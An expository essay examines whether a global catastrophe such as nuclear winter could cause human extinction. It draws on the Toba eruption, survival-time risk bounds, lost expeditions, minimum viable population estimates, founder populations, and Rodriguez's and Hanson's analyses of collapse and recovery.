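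Fighting would do more harm than a failure to share food. Armies might burn grain to keep it from their enemies, and raiders might kill the farmers and mechanics who knew how to produce more. The food lost could be enough to keep millions alive.

Waste would have to be extreme to kill everyone, though. If people destroyed or squandered 99.9 percent of the world's grain, the remaining 980,000 tonnes would still feed about 1.5 million people for three years. The survivors would have to be near that grain, but people who live near grain are the most likely to get it.

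Attacking distant groups also becomes harder as fuel runs out. A raider on foot who carries 25 kg of food and eats 1 kg a day has enough for 25 days, which at 20 km a day allows a trip of about 250 km each way. Groups farther away, or across a sea, would be fairly safe from starving raiders, though not from a navy that still had fuel. In the early months, while ships and aircraft could still move, a nuclear power might try to seize food from a distant country. It would have a strong reason to capture the farms intact.

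Hunger does not always destroy social order. In the siege of Leningrad, which began in 1941, at least 800,000 civilians died, mostly of hunger, but the city kept distributing rations. The anthropologist Raymond Firth studied a famine that followed a 1952 cyclone on Tikopia, a tiny Pacific island. Theft became common, even among people who disapproved of it, but the islanders kept planting and their chiefs kept their authority. Both places eventually received food from outside, which survivors of a global catastrophe could not expect. These cases are evidence that order can last for months under severe hunger, but weaker evidence that it can last for years.

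Eating or burning grain in the first winter would do the most harm if that grain was the seed for the next harvest. Without fertilizer, a hectare of wheat might need 150 kg of seed and yield 1.5 tonnes, so feeding one person for a year takes about 25 kg of seed. Starving people would struggle not to eat it, and in a long winter several plantings might fail. A group that kept 100 kg of seed per person, hidden or well guarded, could lose three crops to the cold and still sow a fourth.

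## What past human survival shows

Whether survivors would find that food and save seed through several lost harvests depends on how well people cope with conditions they have never faced. Many writers think human adaptability makes the species unusually hard to wipe out. *Extinction of the human species* lists the wide range of environments people live in as one of the species' advantages, since a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all of them to cause extinction.

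People reached most of that range with stone tools. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (*Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, 2025) matched 479 dated layers from African archaeological sites with reconstructions of the climate and vegetation at each place and time. From about 70,000 years ago, people spread into a wider range of habitats, from the forests of West and Central Africa to the deserts farther north. The team thinks this flexibility explains why the migration out of Africa about 50,000 years ago succeeded, whereas earlier ones left little or no trace in the DNA of people alive today. People were living in the Arctic by 45,000 years ago and beside the Yana River in Siberia by 32,000 years ago, according to *Earliest Human Presence in North America Dated to the Last Glacial Maximum*.

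People could not always stay in the far north. *Beringia and the peopling of the Western Hemisphere* reports that some remained in subarctic Siberia and on the East European Plain during the coldest part of the last ice age, about 26,500 to 19,000 years ago, though perhaps in much smaller numbers. But archaeologists have found no sign of people in far northeastern Siberia between the time of the Yana sites and about 14,000 years ago. Many local groups must have died out or moved away, and the species survived because other groups lived somewhere better.

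### The Toba eruption

The Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, threw out at least 2,800 cubic kilometers of magma, hundreds of times as much as any eruption in modern times. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that it caused a volcanic winter lasting about six years, followed by a thousand very cold years, and cut humanity to about 10,000 people. The theory seemed to explain genetic evidence that the human population had once been small. If it were true, humans would have come close to extinction in a disaster much milder than a Chicxulub impact.

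Later evidence counts against the idea that the Toba eruption caused a human population crash. In *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, the anthropologist John Hawks points out that volcanoes cool the climate with sulfur, not rock, and that the amount of sulfur is not proportional to the eruption's size. He quotes a study by Chad Yost and colleagues, which concluded that the early models used 10 to 100 times too much sulfur. The study also noted that the long cold period began a few hundred years before the eruption, and that genetic studies find no population crash at the time of the eruption.

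The most detailed climate evidence comes from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where mud builds up in yearly layers. Each wet season leaves a dark band, and each cool, dry season leaves a light band of diatoms, which bloom when cooling and wind mix nutrients up from below. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) found glass from Toba in this mud and examined the bands just above it. The first dry season after the eruption left a thick light band and the next wet season left a faint dark one, so the weather was unusually cool and dry. By the third year the bands were closer to normal.

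The researchers also estimated how much Toba cooled the area. A later natural cold spell must have cooled it by less than about 2 °C, because stronger cooling would have mixed the whole lake and destroyed the fine bands. The chemical signal from Toba was about a quarter of the total range in the samples, so they put its cooling at no more than 1 °C and probably about 0.5 °C. This estimate assumes that the signal grows in proportion to the cooling, and it covers only one part of Africa.

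Archaeologists have found people living through the eruption in several places:

- On the south coast of South Africa, people occupied two sites continuously from 90,000 to 50,000 years ago, according to the University of Wollongong's *Ancient humans flourished through supervolcano eruption*. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, suggest that the area's unusually rich resources may have helped.
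- In northwestern Ethiopia, the dry season seems to have grown longer after the eruption. UT Austin's *Surviving a Volcanic Supereruption May Have Facilitated Human Dispersal Out of Africa* describes how people there ate more fish, which were easy to catch as the waterholes shrank.
- At Dhaba in northern India, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found the same kind of stone tools from about 80,000 to 65,000 years ago. The dates are uncertain by about 3,000 years either way, so one group could have died out and another with similar tools could have replaced it.

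Southeastern Arabia fits the old theory better. Archaeologists have found no sign of people there between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, and the tools after the gap differ from those before it. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* suggests Toba may have helped wipe out the local population. But the gap is 20,000 years long and may have started well before the eruption, so a drying climate could also explain it.

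Where people lived may account for most of this pattern. Black, Lamarque and colleagues ran 42 simulations for *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption*, using either 200 or 2,000 Tg of sulfur dioxide. The world cooled by at most 2.3 °C in the smaller case and 4.1 °C in the larger one. In the larger case, parts of Europe and Asia cooled by up to 10 °C, but sub-Saharan Africa and India had less than a 5 percent chance of cooling by more than 4 °C. Modern humans lived mainly in Africa, while Neanderthals and Denisovans, two related kinds of human, lived in the colder regions. Hawks sees no sign that Neanderthals declined, but Black and colleagues think there is too little evidence from those regions to tell.

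This evidence confirms the doubts about Luke Oman's use of Toba as a guide to a 150 Tg war. The sulfur estimate that Park and colleagues cite equals about 400 Tg of sulfur dioxide, so Toba probably cooled the globe by around 3 °C, compared with 7 to 8 °C in Robock's simulation of the war. Humans did not nearly die out after Toba, but what they survived was probably less severe than a nuclear winter. The simulations support another part of Oman's reasoning, that cooling would be much milder in some places than in others.

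### The argument from survival time

Instead of studying single disasters, one can ask how dangerous nature as a whole could have been, given that people are still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed that natural causes have a constant yearly chance of ending the species, written μ. Then:

*chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)*

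Here e is about 2.718. If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given our species a 1 in 10 chance of lasting that long, and a risk of 1 in 14,000 a 1 in a million chance. The researchers treat the first risk as a likely upper limit and the second as a nearly certain one. Assuming a longer history of survival gives lower limits.

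| Starting point | Years survived | Likely upper limit on yearly risk | Nearly certain upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

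The first row is probably too cautious. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* dates the Ethiopian fossils to at least 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000, which would lower the likely limit to about 1 in 100,000. The last row is more doubtful because it counts the survival of any human species as the survival of humanity, though most of those species are extinct. A typical one lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for missing fossils.

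One objection to this method is that only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own history, so people would find a long record of survival even if they had been extremely lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that very lucky survivors should usually find a short record. Suppose that science takes a million years to develop on average, but extinction typically comes after a thousand. Nearly every such species would die out before it had any scientists. The rare exceptions would have developed science unusually fast, so their scientists would look back on only about a thousand years of history, whereas humans have survived at least 200 times as long.

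When the team added this effect to the calculation, the likely limit rose by less than a factor of two, to about 1 in 53,000, however long science normally takes to develop. The reply fails only if science can't develop early, for example if it always takes about 200,000 years. Every species with scientists would then have survived a long time, so its record would not be evidence about the risk. The team finds such fixed timing implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the timing seems to have depended partly on circumstances.

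Evidence that doesn't depend on human luck supports the reply. Even the higher estimates of mammal extinction rates are around two extinctions per million species per year, and people can study other mammals whether or not they died out. The fossil record also shows about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years.

The survival record limits natural risk less tightly than it may seem. Even the lowest limit in the table, 1 in 870,000 a year, allows a risk of about 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to the rough estimate for nuclear war given earlier. The rarity of mass extinctions, which occur about once in 300,000 centuries, is stronger evidence that natural disasters are the smaller danger.

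These limits don't apply to dangers that people have created, such as nuclear weapons, because our ancestors never faced them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their nearly certain limit on natural risk.

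Modern life can also make natural dangers worse. A new disease can cross the world in a day, and a small asteroid might be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke a real one. The researcher Seth Baum has warned that the survival record doesn't reflect how much people now depend on fragile systems. Foragers did not rely on a power grid, and they all knew how to get food from the land around them.

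### The lost expeditions

Well-equipped people have starved in places where others had lived for centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected several cases in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

In 1845 Sir John Franklin led a British expedition to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. His two ships carried 129 men, food for three years and well over a thousand books. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and in April 1848 the 105 men still alive set out on foot. All of them died, and cut marks on some of the bones show cannibalism. The Netsilik Inuit lived in the same area by spearing seals at breathing holes, catching fish and building houses of snow. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik, and did well.

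Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861 and ran out of food on the way back. At Cooper Creek the Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are edible. The explorers then made their own nardoo flour, ate plenty of it, and grew weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and they probably skipped steps in the Yandruwandha method of preparing it. Both men died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a search party arrived in September 1861.

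The Spanish conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. They failed to find enough food, ate their horses, and sailed away on homemade rafts, most of which were wrecked. Four of the men reached Spanish settlements in Mexico eight years later, after living among native peoples as slaves, traders and healers.

Henrich argues that people survive mainly by copying methods that earlier generations worked out, rather than by improvising. Nobody could easily guess how to make nardoo safe, and a hungry person has no time for experiments. The same problem would face city dwellers who expect to improvise and the occupants of any refuge who plan to live off the land when their stores run out. Franklin's men died despite having excellent stores and a library.

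These cases don't show that people in general are easy to wipe out, because all three expeditions failed in places where other people were feeding themselves. To cause extinction, a global catastrophe would have to kill those people too. King and the four survivors of Narváez's expedition show that newcomers can survive if local people share what they know. But such help can support only so many people. Inuit who met some of Franklin's men gave them seal meat and then moved on because they could not feed such a large party.

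### Who still has the knowledge

Many people can still feed themselves without shops. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether humanity could recover from a collapse, says in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that two billion people practice subsistence farming. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that another 100 million or so work in small-scale fishing or fish for their own food, and tens of millions more live by herding. Many of these people also buy fertilizer, fuel, seed or part of their food, so the number who could manage entirely alone is much smaller. Still, if only one in a thousand of the two billion survived, that would be two million people.

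Rodriguez also argues that a catastrophe would affect some places far less than others. Even if several groups of survivors starved or fought each other to death, she thinks it would be a bizarre coincidence if every group did.

Isolated peoples depend least on the rest of the world. The campaign group Survival International counted 196 uncontacted groups in 2025, most of them in the Amazon. A collapse of trade would hardly affect them, and they might benefit if loggers and miners stopped coming. Their isolation would also delay any epidemic from reaching them. But most of these groups are small and may be too small to last on their own, and each knows how to live in only one kind of forest.

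Local knowledge loses much of its value when local conditions change. A rice farmer in Bangladesh knows when the monsoon usually comes, but the summer monsoons fail in Robock's simulation of a nuclear war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. Cassava and many other tropical crops die in a frost, and their growers have never needed to plan for one. The cooling at the start of the ice ages was mostly slow enough for people to move or change their habits over generations, but a nuclear winter would arrive within a year.

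Some people already farm in conditions closer than most to those of a nuclear winter. In the high Andes of Peru and Bolivia, farmers grow potatoes at around 4,000 meters, where frost can strike in almost any month, and freeze-dry them so that they keep for years. Air temperature falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometer of altitude, so if the region cooled by 5 °C, these farmers could find their usual temperatures about 800 meters lower. They would still have to cope with dimmer light, less rain, and competition with the people already living there.

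Nobody has experienced anything like the darkness after the Chicxulub impact. Arctic hunters are used to months without sun, but the seals and fish they eat would starve once the plankton died, so even they would need stored food.

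## How few survivors would be enough

Survivors who can feed themselves may still be too few to last. The minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting many generations. Smaller groups are vulnerable to bad luck and inbreeding.

Bad luck is the more immediate danger. In a town of thousands, births and deaths average out, but in a band of thirty, a single accident or epidemic can kill most of the adults. If the band raises only five children in a generation, there is also a 1 in 16 chance that they are all the same sex, compared with 1 in 512 for ten children.

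Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with about 100 people, came close to this kind of failure. In November 1885 fifteen men, almost all the able-bodied men on the island, rowed out to trade with a passing ship and never came back. The community survived with some help from outside, which the last people on Earth could not expect. For example, two Italian sailors shipwrecked there in 1892 stayed and married.

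Inbreeding takes longer to do harm, but everyone in a small, isolated group eventually becomes related. Most people carry a few gene variants that would cause serious illness in anyone with two copies. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two copies. Children of first cousins are about 3.5 percentage points more likely than other children to die before adulthood.

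A population of N breeding adults has 2N copies of each gene. If you pick two copies at random from the next generation, there is a 1 in 2N chance that both descend from the same parental copy. Genetic variation therefore shrinks by that fraction every generation:

*share of variation kept after t generations = (1 − 1/(2N))^t*

With N = 50 the group loses 1 percent per generation, and with N = 500 it loses 0.1 percent.

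| Generations | Years (at 25 per generation) | Kept with N = 50 | Kept with N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 37% | 90% |

After six or seven generations at N = 50, the average couple would be about as closely related as first cousins. At N = 500 that would take about 65 generations, or 1,600 years.

N is the effective population, which is usually well below the headcount. It leaves out children and old people, and it falls further if some adults have many more children than others or if the sex ratio is uneven. With m men and f women, the effective number is 4mf/(m + f), so 10 men and 90 women count as 36 people. As a rough guide, an effective population of 50 needs about 150 people, and one of 500 needs about 1,500.

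The table is for a group that never grows, but survivors would have plenty of empty land to expand into. If a breeding population of 50 doubled every generation, it would lose 1 percent of its genetic diversity in the first generation, half a percent in the second and a quarter in the third, and the total would never be much more than 2 percent. Doubling takes four surviving children per couple, which well-fed farming families have often managed but hungry survivors might not. Growth can't bring back rare variants that none of the founders carried, and some rare variants protect against disease. A variant found in one gene copy in a thousand has only about a 10 percent chance of being present among 50 people.

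### Why the estimates differ

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed an effective population size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variation for the long term. Conservation biologists still argue about both numbers. Estimates for people vary even more widely, and many come from studies of starships that would take generations to reach another star.

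Frédéric Marin, an astrophysicist at the University of Strasbourg, simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people would be enough if they followed strict rules about who could have children with whom. He told Euronews (2018) that 98 survivors of a catastrophe on Earth could also carry enough genetic diversity to restore the species. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Minimum crew size for an interstellar generation ship* (2014), the anthropologist John Moore arrived at 150 to 300 people, organized like hunter-gatherer clans with strong rules against marrying kin. The Tech Interactive (2005), a science museum in California, gives a figure of about 160 and adds that genetic engineering could cut it to about 80.

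Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, calculated that a colony ship would need 14,000 to 44,000 people. In a group of 40,000, about 23,000 would be of reproductive age, according to International Business Times' *Colonising Other Worlds 'Will Require 40,000 People'*.

| Estimate | People | Time span | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 98 | 6,300 years | Rules control all mating |
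| Moore | 150–300 | About 200 years | Nobody marries close kin |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | 150 years | The group must stay healthy and survive setbacks |
| Conservation biologists, for wild species | 5,000 adults | 1 to 10 million years | No planning at all |

The last row is from American Scientist's *A Magic Number?*, which describes an Australian team's attempt to find one population target for all threatened species. A longer time span generally requires a larger population, but the difference in time span can't explain the gap between Marin's and Smith's estimates, because Smith's voyage is much shorter.

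The difference comes mostly from how much risk each man accepts. Smith told Euronews that a purely genetic minimum "doesn't deal with real-world concerns". In Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014), he says a group of 10,000 could go through a bad outbreak of disease and still arrive with enough people and diversity to found a new population. In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he asks whether travelers want "to just squeak by" or to go in good health.

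The smaller numbers are more relevant for judging whether a catastrophe would cause extinction, since humanity would only have to barely survive. But they depend on planned mating. Marin's crew would follow a computer's rules about parenthood for 6,300 years, and survivors of a famine probably wouldn't follow such rules for even one generation. Survivors also wouldn't be chosen for their health, age or skills, as a ship's crew would be. However, they could have as many children as they could feed, while a ship's crew has to stay small enough for the ship. Anyone designing a refuge, including a settlement on Mars, has good reason to prefer Smith's numbers, because a refuge whose population would barely survive is poor insurance.

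### What small founder groups achieved

Real populations have grown from a few hundred people or fewer. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with about eighteen Polynesian men and women. Within ten years murder, accident and illness had left only one man alive, along with about ten women and a number of children. The founding group was far smaller than any estimate in the table, but by 1856 the island had 193 people.

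New Zealand is a better comparison, because its founders had to populate a whole country. In 1998, Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues used DNA that mothers pass on to estimate that the Māori descend from about 50 to 100 founding women. David Penny and colleagues later estimated 170 to 230. The founders arrived around 1300, and when James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769 there were perhaps 100,000 Māori.

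Jody Hey (2005) estimated that the Americas had an effective founding population of fewer than 80 people, while Nelson Fagundes and colleagues (2018) estimated about 250. The descendants of those founders, joined by some later migrants, numbered in the tens of millions by 1492. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* reports that American and Oceanic peoples share especially many ancestors within the last 1,000 generations, a sign that both regions once had small populations.

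About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, according to a 2014 study that Luisa Rodriguez cites in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. Inbreeding left them with higher rates of several inherited diseases, including Tay-Sachs and Gaucher disease. Even so, the population grew by an average of about 1.5 percent a year over 700 years, which is very fast for that period.

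These figures are effective sizes, so the actual groups may have been several times larger. The comparison also makes small groups look safer than they were, because populations that died out left no descendants to study. The Polynesians who had lived on Pitcairn centuries earlier were gone when the *Bounty* mutineers arrived. The Norse settlements in Greenland had perhaps 2,000 people and lasted more than 400 years but were empty by about 1500, though some inhabitants may have left rather than died. A few hundred people can be enough, but a couple of thousand may not be if the climate worsens and trade stops.

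Ashkenazi Jews lived among millions of other people, and the first Americans found a continent full of large animals that had never met human hunters. Survivors of a nuclear winter would start with worse land but better tools and seeds.

### A bottleneck 900,000 years ago

A population bottleneck is a period when numbers fall very low before recovering. The most extreme one proposed for our ancestors comes from Hu, Hao and colleagues in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition* (2023). They compared the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Haipeng Li, one of the study's leaders, said in Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago* that about 98.7 percent of human ancestors were lost.

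If this were right, it would show that a small population can last a very long time. At 24 years per generation, 117,000 years is about 4,900 generations. The formula for variation gives (1 − 1/2,560)^4,900, so the population would have kept only about 15 percent of its original variation, not counting new mutations, and still recovered.

The evidence for the bottleneck has not held up well. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*, point out that the signal appears in African populations but not in others. People outside Africa split from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should have left a signal in both groups.

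Deng and colleagues also tested the method, which works from a count of how many people carry each gene variant. Quite different population histories can produce nearly the same count. The researchers simulated genomes from a made-up history with only a mild decline and gave the method the exact count. It found a sharp, severe bottleneck that wasn't there. Two other methods recovered something close to the made-up history.

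*Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model without the bottleneck fits the real data better. Fossils also give reason to doubt the bottleneck. In *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum says that if climate change had such severe effects worldwide, it is surprising that the fossil record doesn't show more of a gap everywhere.

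Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) present evidence for a different bottleneck in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans*. They argue that our ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. The population that supplied about 80 percent of our ancestry went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, and no model without it fit the data comparably well. But the other population had an effective size of about 39,000, so our ancestors as a whole were not close to extinction.

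### Rodriguez's three cases

In her 2020 essay, Rodriguez asked how many deaths it would take for a collapse of civilization to lead fairly directly to extinction. She assumed a minimum viable population of 100 to 1,000 people. A reader traced that range to Hanson's *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) and the work it cites. The reader argued that the true minimum is probably lower, because badly inbred people could still have children and natural selection would gradually remove the harmful genetic variants. Rodriguez likewise writes that falling below the minimum makes extinction more likely but not inevitable.

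She considered three catastrophes:

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere if half the world's people died but nothing was destroyed. If it did collapse everywhere, she expects 10 to 100 million people to survive the fighting over supplies. A reader thought even this too pessimistic, because each survivor would have twice as much farmland and oil as before, and the Black Death did not reduce the food produced per survivor.

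Rodriguez expects leftover goods to support survivors for one to ten years, and they could use that time to learn skills from books. In the *SAS Survival Handbook*, she easily found almost all the techniques that could have saved Joseph Henrich's lost explorers. Such instructions would help, but someone who has only read how to spear a seal would still need a lot of practice to do it.

If 800,000 survivors spread evenly over the land in bands of ten, each band would have an area about 43 km across, roughly the size of Oxfordshire. Rodriguez thinks the bands would find each other at rivers, roads and ruined cities, or by lighting beacons or repairing radios. They might avoid strangers for years for fear of disease or violence, but she doubts that thousands of groups would all do so for a generation. Clark Chapman's 800 survivors of a giant impact would have much more trouble finding each other.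 In bands of ten, each would have an area nearly 1,400 km across, close to the size of Mexico.

Rodriguez's best guess, which she did not derive from a model, is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This range is well above her minimum viable population because the survivors would be scattered and would still face crop failures, storms and epidemics. She did not account for ruined infrastructure or a colder climate, so the threshold could be higher after a catastrophe that also caused those.

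### Groups that share a fate

Rodriguez supports her conclusions with a calculation. Suppose 800,000 survivors form 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

If the same people form 80 groups of 10,000, each still with a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45 percent. The risk jumps because the calculation assumes that larger groups are no safer than small ones. That is hard to believe, because a group of 10,000 contains ten groups of 1,000. If each of those has an independent 1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all ten die out is about 90 percent. Rodriguez's upper limit for a group of 10,000 is also 90 percent, and using it for each of the 80 groups brings the chance of extinction back down to about 1 in 5,000.

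The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose there is a probability c that one shared cause, such as an engineered disease or a darkness that outlasts everyone's food, kills every group. Otherwise each of the n groups dies out independently with probability q. Then:

*chance that everyone dies = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ*

With 800 groups, q = 0.99 and c = 1 percent, the chance of extinction is about 1.03 percent, more than 30 times as high as before. With 8,000 groups it is still 1 percent. Adding similar groups shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change c, the correlated risk, so the chance of extinction can't fall below c. Only groups that would escape the shared cause can lower that limit.

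An error in q, the probability that any one group dies out, has much the same effect because it applies to every group at once. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true value of q is 99.99 percent, the overall probability of extinction rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 9 percent.

Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her figures too low, and mentions a cold climate and shared psychological trauma as possible causes. She still considers independence a fairly safe assumption when 800,000 people are scattered around the world. She is probably right about droughts, storms and local epidemics. She worries more about survivors all ending up in one small area, such as a part of Australia, where a single disaster could reach everyone. This is more plausible after a nuclear winter, because the places with food would attract people from everywhere else.

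### Conflict and indirect routes

The most detailed criticism of the essay is in the comments under it, and much of that criticism is about war. Rodriguez expects violence to subside once there is enough food for everyone left alive. One reader replied that people also fight for power and revenge, and that billions of deaths would give survivors many reasons to seek revenge. Another pointed out that groups who all want peace can still attack first because each fears that the others will.

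She also thinks people struggling to feed themselves could hardly use weapons of mass destruction. But survivors might regain the ability to use leftover weapons before they rebuilt governments, treaties or a balance of power. This suggests that a partial collapse, with some countries' armed forces still working, could be more dangerous than a complete one.

Future weapons might matter more than today's. One reader, who thought Rodriguez too pessimistic about most of her cases, expected the main danger to come from a war fought with millions of nuclear weapons, large stocks of biological weapons, and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Such a war would be a shared cause of death for the scattered groups whose isolation protects them in Rodriguez's calculation, because the drones would seek them out.

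Her conclusions cover only about a generation, and she deliberately left out the possibility of a second catastrophe or of centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. One reader accepted that a collapse was unlikely to kill everyone directly, but had always worried more that it would lead to further wars, permanent stagnation, or a recovery under much worse governments.

The more slowly survivors' numbers grew, the longer they would be exposed to these dangers. At 1 percent a year, 800,000 people would become 8 million in about 230 years. Michael Gurven, an anthropologist who studies population crashes in prehistory, told UC Santa Barbara that humans are "quick to bounce back after a catastrophe." But from the beginning of farming to 1700, the world's population grew by an average of only about 0.04 percent a year, and at that rate reaching 8 million would take nearly 6,000 years.

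## Whether survivors would rebuild

Survivors of a catastrophe could go on having children for thousands of years without ever regaining industry. Without telescopes, rockets or a world grain trade, they would be less able to prevent or survive the next catastrophe. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls the fate of survivors perhaps the largest uncertainty in its field.

### Starting again from a hundred people

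The economist Robin Hanson assumed that humanity could recover from as few as 100 people living near each other. That is too few to run an industrial society and perhaps too few to farm. Machines would soon break, and most books would describe things that 100 people could not do. He expected the survivors to hunt and gather first, take up farming when there were enough of them, and return to industry when farmers had become numerous. He thought their descendants would reach today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

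How long survivors would take to regrow the population depends on how soon they could farm. By Hanson's estimates, the number of foragers doubled every 250,000 years and the number of farmers every 1,000 years. Growing from 100 people to eight billion takes about 26 doublings, or 26,000 years at the farmers' rate and 6.5 million years at the foragers'. The foragers' rate is surely too slow for survivors, because it includes the time our ancestors took to invent the tools that let them live in new places. But forgetting how to farm could still delay a group's recovery for a very long time.

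Hanson also asked how likely a disaster is to leave a number of people close to the threshold of 100. If everyone were about equally vulnerable, a disaster would leave either a great many people or nobody. But people differ in where they live, what they have stored and how healthy they are, so he preferred a formula in which survivors dwindle gradually:

*survivors = T² / (S + T)*

T is the population before the disaster, and S is the disaster's strength, measured as the number of people it would kill if the population were unlimited. In a population of eight billion, a disaster of strength eight billion kills half the people, and a disaster a hundred times stronger leaves about 1 percent alive.

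Hanson combined this formula with the death tolls of past wars. He estimated a yearly chance of about 1 in 500,000 that fewer than 100 people would survive, the number he assumed recovery requires, and less than 1 in 3 million that no one would. So in at least five out of six of the disasters that end humanity in his model, some people survive at first. Halving the number needed for recovery would cut the risk by about a quarter. But Hanson chose the threshold of 100 somewhat arbitrarily, and no war in his data killed more than a few percent of humanity.

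### How long regrowth would take

A population that grows by a fraction r each year takes ln(P₁/P₀) / ln(1 + r) years to get from P₀ to P₁. The table shows how long 10,000 survivors would take to reach 100 million, roughly the world's population at some point in the first millennium BC. The last column uses an illustrative, constant 1 in 10,000 chance per year that they are wiped out.

| Growth per year | Years to reach 100 million | Chance of lasting that long |
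|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 40% |
| 0.5% | 1,850 | 83% |
| 1% | 930 | 91% |

As Spears and Geruso emphasize in *With a Whimper* (2023), a small population is easier to wipe out than a large one, so fast growth in the first few centuries would help survivors most.

The same growth would take 23,000 years at 0.04 percent a year, the average for farming populations before 1700. Survivors could probably multiply faster, because they would have empty land and might remember that germs cause disease. The Māori managed a little over 1 percent a year for almost five centuries without knowing about germs.

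Birth rates might stay low after a catastrophe, though. In most rich countries, couples now have too few children to replace themselves. *Depopulation and Longtermism*, the 2025 book chapter that grew out of *With a Whimper*, warns that a few centuries of low birth rates could shrink humanity to a few hundred million without any disaster. The people most likely to survive a collapse are subsistence farmers, who mostly have larger families, so low birth rates are a bigger worry after a catastrophe that leaves modern cities working.

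### What survivors would inherit

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for optimism about rebuilding in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video script based on his chapter on collapse, concludes that humanity would probably recover from the loss of 99 percent of its people, though this could take centuries. Survivors would have tools and machines to copy, as well as crops and livestock that farmers spent thousands of years improving, and many would already know how to farm.

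In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez says she thinks survivors would quickly take up farming again if the climate allowed, because it arose separately in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, soon after the last ice age ended. They could melt down scrap metal and would not have to reinvent difficult parts such as the precision screw, which took 200 to 300 years to perfect. About 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries.

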